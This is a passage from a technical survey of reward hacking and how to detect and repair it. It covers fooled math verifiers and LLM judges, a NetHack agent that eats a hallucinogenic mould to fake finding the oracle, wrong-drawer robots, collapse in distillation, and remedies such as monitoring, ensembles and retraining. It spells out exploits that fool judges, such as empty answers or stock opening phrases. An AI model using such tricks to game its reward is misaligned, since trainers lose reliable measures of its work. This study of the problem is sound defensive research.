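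The rule-based programs also missed more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem grows as agents improve. A learned verifier can recognise that two differently written answers mean the same thing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong verifier matters most when answers are hard to check by rule.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, using a program to judge its answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model reviewed every answer the program rejected and could overrule the rejection. The agent averaged 57.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% when the program judged alone. Training with the language model took about a quarter longer.

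The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that a program had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. By the usual test, this made it a better reward network. To see whether it stayed accurate during the agent's training, they had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judge the agent's answers to 1,000 problems at each checkpoint.

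The rewards from the small verifier and GPT-4o agreed for about 450 training steps. Then the small verifier's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's stopped tracking it and later fell steeply. The agent had learned that the small verifier would accept a single symbol, or a long stretch of meaningless text, as a correct answer.

The table compares this verifier with general-verifier, a model of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned for the same job. Each learned verifier saw only the answers that the program had rejected. The scores are percentages of test problems solved:

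| Training problems | Before training | Program only | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| Science (WebInstruct-Verified) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out most of the damage. In the science run, the fine-tuned verifier's average reward ended about 0.2 higher than GPT-4o's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent finished slightly worse than it started.

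To find out how easily verifiers can be fooled, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the fakes made of empty symbols and 10.6% of those made of gibberish. Before fine-tuning, the same model accepted 23.6% and 20.8%. The original model was therefore about as easy to fool, yet the agent trained on its verdicts never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their agent was too weak to find the flaw. The agent may also have missed it by chance, since training can reinforce a fake answer only after the agent has produced one. A run without reward hacking therefore doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

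One verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer. It has 3 billion parameters and gives its verdict immediately, without written reasoning. When it served as the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues think a fake answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, for example by opening with an assurance that the answer is correct. This fits the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, in which judges that answered immediately usually trained better agents.

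### A judge ten times the size of its agent

A larger judge is not necessarily safer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 30,000 questions, using the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, then replied yes or no. During training, the agent's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

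The researchers then gave the trained agent 5,000 new questions. In 94% of its answers, it wrote a two-word phrase to introduce its reasoning and then stopped. Almost all its other answers were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct, although they contained no solutions.

Zhao and colleagues went on to test ten empty answers, some of them only a space or a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often different judges accepted them:

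| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the tendency to accept empty answers varied unevenly with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted few, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed poorly with GPT-4o's. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted many empty answers, those with 7 and 14 billion accepted few, and those with 32 and 72 billion accepted many again.

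Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the problem themselves, match their own solution to the reference answer, and reply yes without properly checking the agent's answer. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. On school mathematics problems, the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

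This may also explain why the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted at most 1.3% of the main kinds of fake answer in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Their standard instructions for models without verifier training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. If so, the wording of the instructions can matter more than the size of the judge. The difference in instructions may also account for part of the apparent harm from fine-tuning, because the instructions for fine-tuned verifiers included the question.

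Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, this lowered the error rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on school mathematics.

Training the judge on examples of the exploit worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge. It accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and it agreed with human judges as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% on average. The fragments mainly lowered the worst case, which was 11.5%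 without them. These tests used a fixed list of phrases, but an agent in training keeps producing new ones.

### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

A reward network can also give an agent the skills to exploit a flaw outside the network. This happened in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon with different levels in every game. The game shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when a door opens or the player kills a monster.

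In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages to build a reward. They showed Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 500,000 pairs of messages and asked it to choose the one in each pair that suggested better progress, or neither. A small convolutional network then learned from these choices to score each message. It reads only the message, character by character, so the agent can play without waiting for the large model.

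Two adjustments made the scores easier to learn from. Any score below a threshold counted as zero, which removed some of the noise in the language model's choices. The reward for a message also shrank each time it reappeared in the same game, so the agent gained less from repeating one event.

An agent trained only on the small network's reward earned more points than one trained directly on the points. The network rewarded events that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, so the agent got useful feedback long before it earned points. An agent trained on both rewards earned even more points.

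The researchers then tried the combined reward on a much harder task, finding a character called the oracle. The oracle lives more than five levels down, and the game gives a task reward of 50 only for finding it. According to the game's own check, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

Klissarov and colleagues observed that the agent almost never went below the first level. It waited there, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster that contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mould and ate it. While the player is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other characters. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle. The check tested only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so the task counted as complete.

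The proxy success rate was therefore about 30%, although the agent hardly ever reached the real oracle. The faulty score came from the game's check, not from the small network. But an agent trained on the check alone never learned the trick, because it could not survive long enough or fight well enough to carry it out. The agent that did learn the trick got those skills from training on the small network's reward as well. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour together.

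Potential-based shaping would not have prevented this exploit. It preserves the best policy for whatever reward the trainers specify, even if that policy exploits a flaw in the reward. A well-designed shaping bonus can also lead the agent to the flaw sooner.

The agent's behavior changed when the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions but kept nearly the same meaning. With the resulting reward, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high score, so a test on that task would not have revealed the effect. The agent also made progress when the researchers corrected the check to exclude hallucinations, although the agent succeeded less often.

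### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In the verifier experiments and in NetHack, the agent did almost nothing the trainers wanted once it had found the exploit. Robots can learn the task and the exploit at the same time, which makes the exploit harder to notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above it stood partly open. The agent had 252 million parameters and got its reward from Robometer, a network that reads an instruction and eight camera images and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded.

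The researchers trained the agent in simulation, where they could measure exactly which drawer had moved. The table shows the change in percentage points from a starting point of 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot opens the upper drawer further and does not open the middle one far enough.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Robometer score |
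|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 |
| Simulator's measurement of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |

When Robometer supplied the reward, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose by about the same amount in all five training runs. Training on the simulator's measurement, the true reward, raised only successes. RoboReward-8B, a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 times as many as the agent, had the same flaw as Robometer.

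The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested each kind of agent in 120 trials, without further training. Agents trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Their success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a trainer who tracked only successes would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

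A standard accuracy test would not have caught the problem either. Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and these are easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of the total. Against those, Robometer ranked the success higher just 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

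$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Easy comparisons dominate the average behind Robometer's 0.91 accuracy, so the one mistake that training later amplifies barely affects the score.

### Why both outcomes grow together

The growth of wrong-drawer failures follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β). For a whole class of outcomes c, such as all wrong-drawer failures, the new probability is

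$$p_\beta(c) \;\propto\; p_0(c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]$$

where p₀(c) is the probability before training. When β is very large, the agent hardly changes. As β comes down from there, the probability of each class at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

A class of outcomes becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over everything the agent does, even if it scores lower than success.

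Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. As an illustration, suppose every attempt scores exactly the average for its class, and let β be 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
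| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

The measured shares after training were 27% and 25%, close to this rough calculation. Both outcomes became more common as low-scoring failures became rarer. If training continues until those failures are rare, successes and wrong-drawer failures can only increase by replacing each other, and the outcome with the highest scores becomes more common. One training method reached this stage in a simpler version of the experiment, in which the agent could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. Wrong-drawer failures became the main outcome and success fell, as in the usual overoptimisation curve.

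In a second task, Luo and colleagues predicted the exploit before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube, but the agent chose a cube mostly by its position. The alternative to stacking the wrong cube was therefore stacking the correct one, rather than failing in some other way, so the researchers compared the scores for those two outcomes in three arrangements of the cubes. In one arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training with Robometer would make wrong stacks more common, and the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in the other two arrangements, and training eliminated wrong stacks in both.

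Trainers can use the same comparison to check any reward network before training an agent with it. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained agent, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and someone has to label the attempts in which the agent acted on the wrong object. The predictions were right in all nine cases, although the researchers made two of them only after training. The check covers only failures that the trainers think to label.

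Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by removing credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they copied the simulation state, returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place, rendered new images, and scored them with Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position and the middle one still closed. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. On the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

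Producing new images without moving the objects back did not help, which shows that the improvement came from the reset. Giving zero reward whenever an unmentioned object moved also failed, because the robot often nudged the other drawers during successful attempts. The fix requires a simulator during training, but agents trained this way also did better on the physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

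### A teacher that favours endless repetition

On-policy distillation rewards each token by the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the agent's. One would expect a good teacher to favour text like its own, but Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found that this is not always so. They compared a run that went well with one that collapsed. The first used JustRL-1.5B to teach DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model from which JustRL had itself been trained. The other used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained to answer questions. These are the results on three years of AIME problems:

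| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its agent before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its agent after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its agent before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
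| Its agent after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

JustRL's agent gained 16.2 points and came to write much as its teacher did. Qwen3-4B's agent learned to keep writing until it reached the length limit in 99.4% of its answers, and 38% of its answers repeated themselves severely. Its teacher's answers averaged about 3,000 tokens, almost always ended normally, and did not repeat themselves severely.

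The training loss did not reveal the collapse, since it converged just as smoothly as in the successful run. Accuracy even rose by 5.2 points, much as the robots' success rate rose while they learned to open the wrong drawer. The algorithm had worked as intended and moved the agent strongly toward the kinds of answers that the teacher scored highest, but those answers were bad.

Cui and colleagues showed this with a test that needs no training. They took answers that the agent had written before distillation, computed each answer's average reward per token, and sorted the answers by that average into ten equal groups. For each group, they measured how often the answers were correct, how long they were, and how many were repetitive.

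With JustRL as the teacher, answers in the higher-reward groups were more often correct and were shorter, closer to the teacher's average length. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, correctness stayed close to zero in every group, while length and repetition rose sharply in the groups with the highest rewards. Only about 4% of the untrained agent's answers were severely repetitive, but they earned such high rewards that training made them common. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

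A likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose the agent gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, so the reward is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Once a sentence has appeared many times, both models give its next repetition a high probability. If the agent gives the next token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the reward is only −0.01. An answer with 1,000 typical tokens averages −0.92 per token. If the agent adds 7,000 tokens of repetition, the average rises to −0.12, even though the answer is worse. The teacher would rarely start such a loop, but it gives a high probability to continuing one that the agent has started.

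In the successful run too, the agent mostly learned to repeat what it could already do, which here meant producing correct solutions. After training, it solved many more problems on its first attempt. But Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained agent could solve when they allowed the untrained agent up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The outcome of training depended on whether the teacher's scores reinforced the agent's good existing habits or its bad ones.

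That points to two remedies, neither of which changes the teacher. One is masking, which removes answers that reach the length limit from the update. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, masking raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though it left only about 10% of the answers to learn from. The masked run at first developed much like the original, but its answers became shorter again as the mask took effect. With the other two teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points.

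The other remedy is supervised warm-up, in which the agent first learns to imitate example answers. It then rarely writes the long, repetitive text that the teacher would reward. An agent with a warm-up never collapsed and reached 16.4%, but some of that advantage came from starting distillation as a better model rather than from avoiding the exploit. The example answers also have to be good. Bao and colleagues' agent got much worse when it first imitated a weak teacher's answers.

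Qwen3-4B has more than twice as many parameters as the agent it taught, so a reward network's small size cannot be the only cause of reward hacking. The log-ratio in Direct-OPD becomes unreliable when the agent writes text that neither small checkpoint would produce. The reward from Qwen3-4B instead failed because the teacher's probabilities, which may have been reasonable predictions of the next word, did not measure whether the answer was good.

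### Scores for unfamiliar outputs

The learned scorers failed on outputs unlike their training data or anything they would have written themselves. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier was trained on real attempts to solve problems, which do not consist of a single bracket. Qwen3-4B almost never repeats a sentence until it runs out of space. Luo and colleagues attribute Robometer's mistake to its training data and recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. NetHack fits this pattern less closely, because the small network scored ordinary game messages. The programmers of the game's check had not planned for a player who was hallucinating.

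Accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well a reward network would work in training, because such tests consist mostly of ordinary outputs, while reinforcement learning reinforces whatever outputs score highest, ordinary or not. The 72-billion-parameter judge's judgements closely matched those of human judges on ordinary answers, and the fine-tuned verifier had improved on its test before it failed in training.

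However, an agent may already produce outputs that are unfamiliar to the reward network before training begins. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before training, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base repeated itself in 4% of its answers. Trainers could have found both problems by scoring a few hundred outputs from each untrained agent and examining the highest-scoring ones. This would probably not have caught the agent that learned to answer with a single symbol, because its exploit appeared only after about 450 steps. Finding that kind of exploit requires a second, independent judgement of the agent's outputs during training.

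## Checking and repairing the reward during training

Trainers can use a slow, expensive second judge to check the reward during training, because it scores only about a hundred of the agent's answers at a time, whereas the reward network has to score every one. When the two disagree, the trainers can stop and keep the best version of the agent so far, or repair the reward and continue training.

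### Testing the reward before training

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is a poor predictor of the trained agent's quality, though it is the usual basis for choosing one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent, each with a different generative reward model. The accuracy of the two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The agent trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, while the other agent's average score collapsed.

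The researchers suspect that the reasons behind the verdicts made the difference. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. An agent trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

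Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained agent's average score (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of comparisons with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These figures come from a handful of reward models, none smaller than the agent. Their accuracies on one benchmark all fell between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. One strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a reward model's reasons matched them.

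Training a reward model for accuracy alone can make it worse at training an agent. Lai and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% by rewarding correct verdicts. The agent trained with the improved model averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the original. When they rewarded a verdict only if its reasons were also right, the model's accuracy was about the same, at 89.8%, but the agent averaged 59.7.

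*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced that benchmark, concludes that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. It advises trainers to adapt the top reward model's training recipe to their own setup rather than use the model itself. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks mislead partly because, during training, the reward model scores only the agent's own answers to the training prompts, and both can differ greatly from those in a benchmark.

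A better test therefore uses the agent's own answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a statistic for this purpose. They assume that a small update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy reward. The judge's average score then changes by about

$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x,y)\; R_{\mathrm{judge}}(x,y)\big]$$

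where η is the size of the update. Suppose three equally likely answers have proxy advantages of 1, 0 and −1, and the judge gives them 60, 70 and 40 points. The average product is (60 − 40)/3, or 6.7, so training should at first raise the judge's score, even though the reward network does not rank the best answer first.

The product depends on the scale of both scores, so Ye and Benton use the correlation between the two sets of advantages instead. They compute it for each prompt and then average over prompts. In the example, the average is 0.65. A clean measurement takes about a thousand judged answers, and they used 16 answers to each of 50 or 60 prompts. The same answers also give the reward variance, and sorting them by reward shows what the agent would learn to write more often.

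A positive correlation describes only the next small update. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the correlation fell during training, and fell faster with rewards that the agent soon exploited. In some later stages it was still positive while the judge's score was falling. The test is useful for rejecting a bad reward network or choosing between similar ones, but trainers still have to monitor the run.

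### Watching the run

A monitoring routine for a language model can be quite simple:

1. Set aside about 100 prompts that the agent does not train on.
2. Every 50 to 100 steps, save a checkpoint and have the agent answer these prompts.
3. Score the answers with both the reward network and the judge, and plot the two averages.
4. Record the average length, the share of answers with repeated sentences, the most common opening phrases and the KL divergence.
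5. Read the answers with the highest proxy reward.

The simple counts can explain a fall in the judge's score. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the score dropped sharply around step 700 because the agent's stories had become extremely long and begun to switch languages. Reading the top answers matters because averages can hide disagreement about them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and true reward, rather than only their averages, because errors among high-scoring answers affect training most.

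The judge's average is noisy, so the trainers need to decide in advance how large a fall counts. If the change in score on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change over 100 prompts has a standard error of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. A fall of 1 point could easily be chance, while a fall of more than 3 points is unlikely to be. But over many checks, some large falls will happen by chance, so it is safer to wait for a second one.

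The following log is invented. The judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and the standard error of a change is 1.5 points.

| Step | Proxy reward | Judge's score | Average words | Answers with the same opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 52 | 210 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 57 | 225 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 61 | 240 | 7% |
| 300 | 1.5 | 63 | 270 | 12% |
| 400 | 1.9 | 62 | 330 | 25% |
| 500 | 2.3 | 59 | 410 | 46% |
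| 600 | 2.6 | 57 | 520 | 68% |

Suppose the rule is to stop when the judge's score is more than 3 points below its best value at two checks in a row. The best score is 63, at step 300. The score is 4 points below that at step 500 and 6 points below it at step 600, so the trainers stop training at step 600 and go back to the checkpoint from step 300. The proxy reward gives no warning at any point, but the answers' growing length and repeated opening would justify a closer look by step 400.

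Under Ye and Benton's rule, training continues unless the score has dropped by more than one standard deviation since the previous check. Such a rule can miss a slow decline. In the invented log, neighbouring scores never differ by more than 3 points on the way down, so a 3-point limit on the drop between checks would never have stopped the run. Comparing each score with the best checkpoint's score avoids this problem, but the best score is partly luck, so the trainers should score that checkpoint again on new answers.

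The judge also has flaws. When Ye and Benton trained agents directly on their strong judge's scores, the agents' outputs eventually became nearly alike, and they had to stop training manually. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the reward network, especially if the reward network learned from that judge's labels. Trainers can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different model family, mixing a few deliberately empty or nonsensical answers into each sample, and having people check occasionally. If they use the judge to choose among many runs, they should use a different judge for the final evaluation, because repeated selection favours whatever the first judge overrates.

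### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If an exploit fools only one of them, the others can reveal it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in the random starting numbers of the scoring layer and in the order of the data. The researchers combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last of these is

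$$r(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where k is the number of reward models, r̄ is their average score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Invented scores show the difference, with λ at 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fools one reward model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
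| Fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

With averaging, the answer that fools one reward model scores higher than the good answer. With the two cautious rules it does not, but the answer that fools all five models scores higher than the good answer under all three rules.

Coste and colleagues trained an agent with 1.4 billion parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. They used reward models with 44 million parameters to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With these noisy labels, the true reward still peaked and then fell under averaging, but not under the cautious rules.

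In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone delayed the drop in performance but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the drop without noticeably reducing the agent's gains. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced those gains.

Small reward networks make it practical to use an ensemble. Five networks of 44 million parameters have 220 million in total, less than a sixth of the agent's 1.4 billion. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit added to that of using a larger reward model.

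The scores need a common scale before they are combined. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used an early ensemble of this kind on simulated robots. Its five small networks learned from ranked demonstrations by a half-trained agent, and each network's output was divided by its standard deviation before averaging. When the rule takes the lowest score, the arbitrary zero points matter too, because a reward model whose scores all happened to be 5 points lower would determine every reward by itself.

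An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. The lowest score is a safe estimate only if at least one member does not overrate the answer. Five networks trained from the same starting weights on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If the people who made the comparisons preferred long answers, all five will reward length. Members with different starting networks or different data should share fewer errors, but each takes more work to build.

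### Averaging the weights

Running several reward models takes extra compute on every answer. Weight averaging avoids this by merging them into one network before training starts. Ramé and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as weight averaged reward models, or WARM. Each weight φ of the merged network is the average of the corresponding weights in the k originals:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i$$

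Averaging the weights of several reward networks requires that they have identical structure, and in practice they should also start from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from different random starts can store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights would then destroy that feature. In a network that only multiplied and added, averaging the weights of the last layer would give exactly the average score. Real networks are more complicated, so the merged network's scores can differ from the ensemble's average.

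Ramé and colleagues found that the merged network could outperform an ensemble. Wolf and colleagues found a clear difference only at moderate KL divergence. Their reward models came from successive rounds of training, each with data from a different agent, which made them harder to merge than networks trained on similar data.

Merging also discards information that the cautious rules need. A merged network gives one score, so trainers cannot see when the original networks disagree, such as when one would give 7 and the others 1. It uses less compute than an ensemble, but it cannot remove an error that all the originals share.

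### Fitting the agent to a family of reward models

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* applies the same caution to an agent that learns from a fixed set of answers. It starts from a weakness of direct preference optimisation, which is that the loss for a comparison never reaches zero, so a single recorded choice can keep pushing the implicit rewards of the two answers further apart. The loss is 0.31 when those rewards differ by 1, 0.13 when they differ by 2 and 0.007 when they differ by 5.

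The paper proves that, when an agent has one weight per answer and each answer appears in only one comparison, the agent can reach the lowest possible loss while giving almost all its probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The KL coefficient slows the drift toward this outcome but does not prevent it. Reward model distillation avoids it by giving the difference a finite target, the gap between the reward model's scores.

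The target can still be wrong, so the paper adds a family F of plausible reward models and maximises the improvement according to the least favourable one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in F}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If one member scores a change in the agent at +2 points and another at -1, the change counts as -1. Subtracting the starting agent's average removes each member's arbitrary zero point. The paper shows that adding another KL term to the ordinary distillation loss can solve this problem.

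The agents did about as well as with earlier methods that learn directly from preferences when the comparisons were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased. The answers are fixed, so trainers can compute all the rewards once in advance, which makes even large reward models practical. But the family has to include at least one reasonable reward model, and the fixed answers have to be varied enough to cover what the agent might write, because no model in the family will have scored any new kind of answer the agent produces later.

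### Retraining on the agent's new answers

Retraining the reward model deals directly with new kinds of answers. Trainers stop the run, collect comparisons between the agent's latest answers, train a new reward model and start again. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter agent, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

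The best procedure trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and reset the agent to its original weights at the start of every round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the agent had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and true reward remained.

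Some of this gain came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did far better than the first, with no more data, so the agent's new answers contributed to the gain too. The first reward model was probably weak because it had only a thousand comparisons, and retraining may add less to a reward model that starts with a large dataset.

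Training went badly when each round continued from the latest agent instead of a reset one. The agent overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had improved. By then the agent's answers had lost much of their variety, which left little for a better reward to reinforce. Starting from weights partway between the previous starting point and the latest agent helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. These results are a strong reason to stop early and keep old checkpoints.

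Wolf and colleagues also kept the reward models from earlier rounds and combined them. When each model had 70 million parameters, neither an ensemble nor a weight average clearly beat the latest reward model alone. At 160 million parameters, ensembles did much better, particularly when the agent trained on the lowest of their scores. By the fourth round, they performed nearly as well as a single reward model trained on all the comparisons.

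Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why comparing an agent's new answers is more useful than making more comparisons of its old ones. A comparison provides little information about good answers if the agent that wrote the pair rarely produces any. As the agent improves, each batch contains more good answers, so the comparisons become more informative and the next improvement is easier. In their simplified model, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows with log(1/ε) if the agent keeps writing new answers, but with 1/ε² if all the answers come from the starting agent. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring other terms.

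The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the true reward, apart from the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. A judge with a consistent bias would pass that bias on faster. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate answers. Retraining also needs new judgements in every round, and training the reward model takes more compute as the comparisons accumulate.

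### Fresh data in distillation

An agent that imitates a teacher model can also exploit the teacher's mistakes. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher hacking. It occurs when the student gets closer to its teacher, even on prompts it has not seen, while moving away from the behaviour the teacher was supposed to represent.

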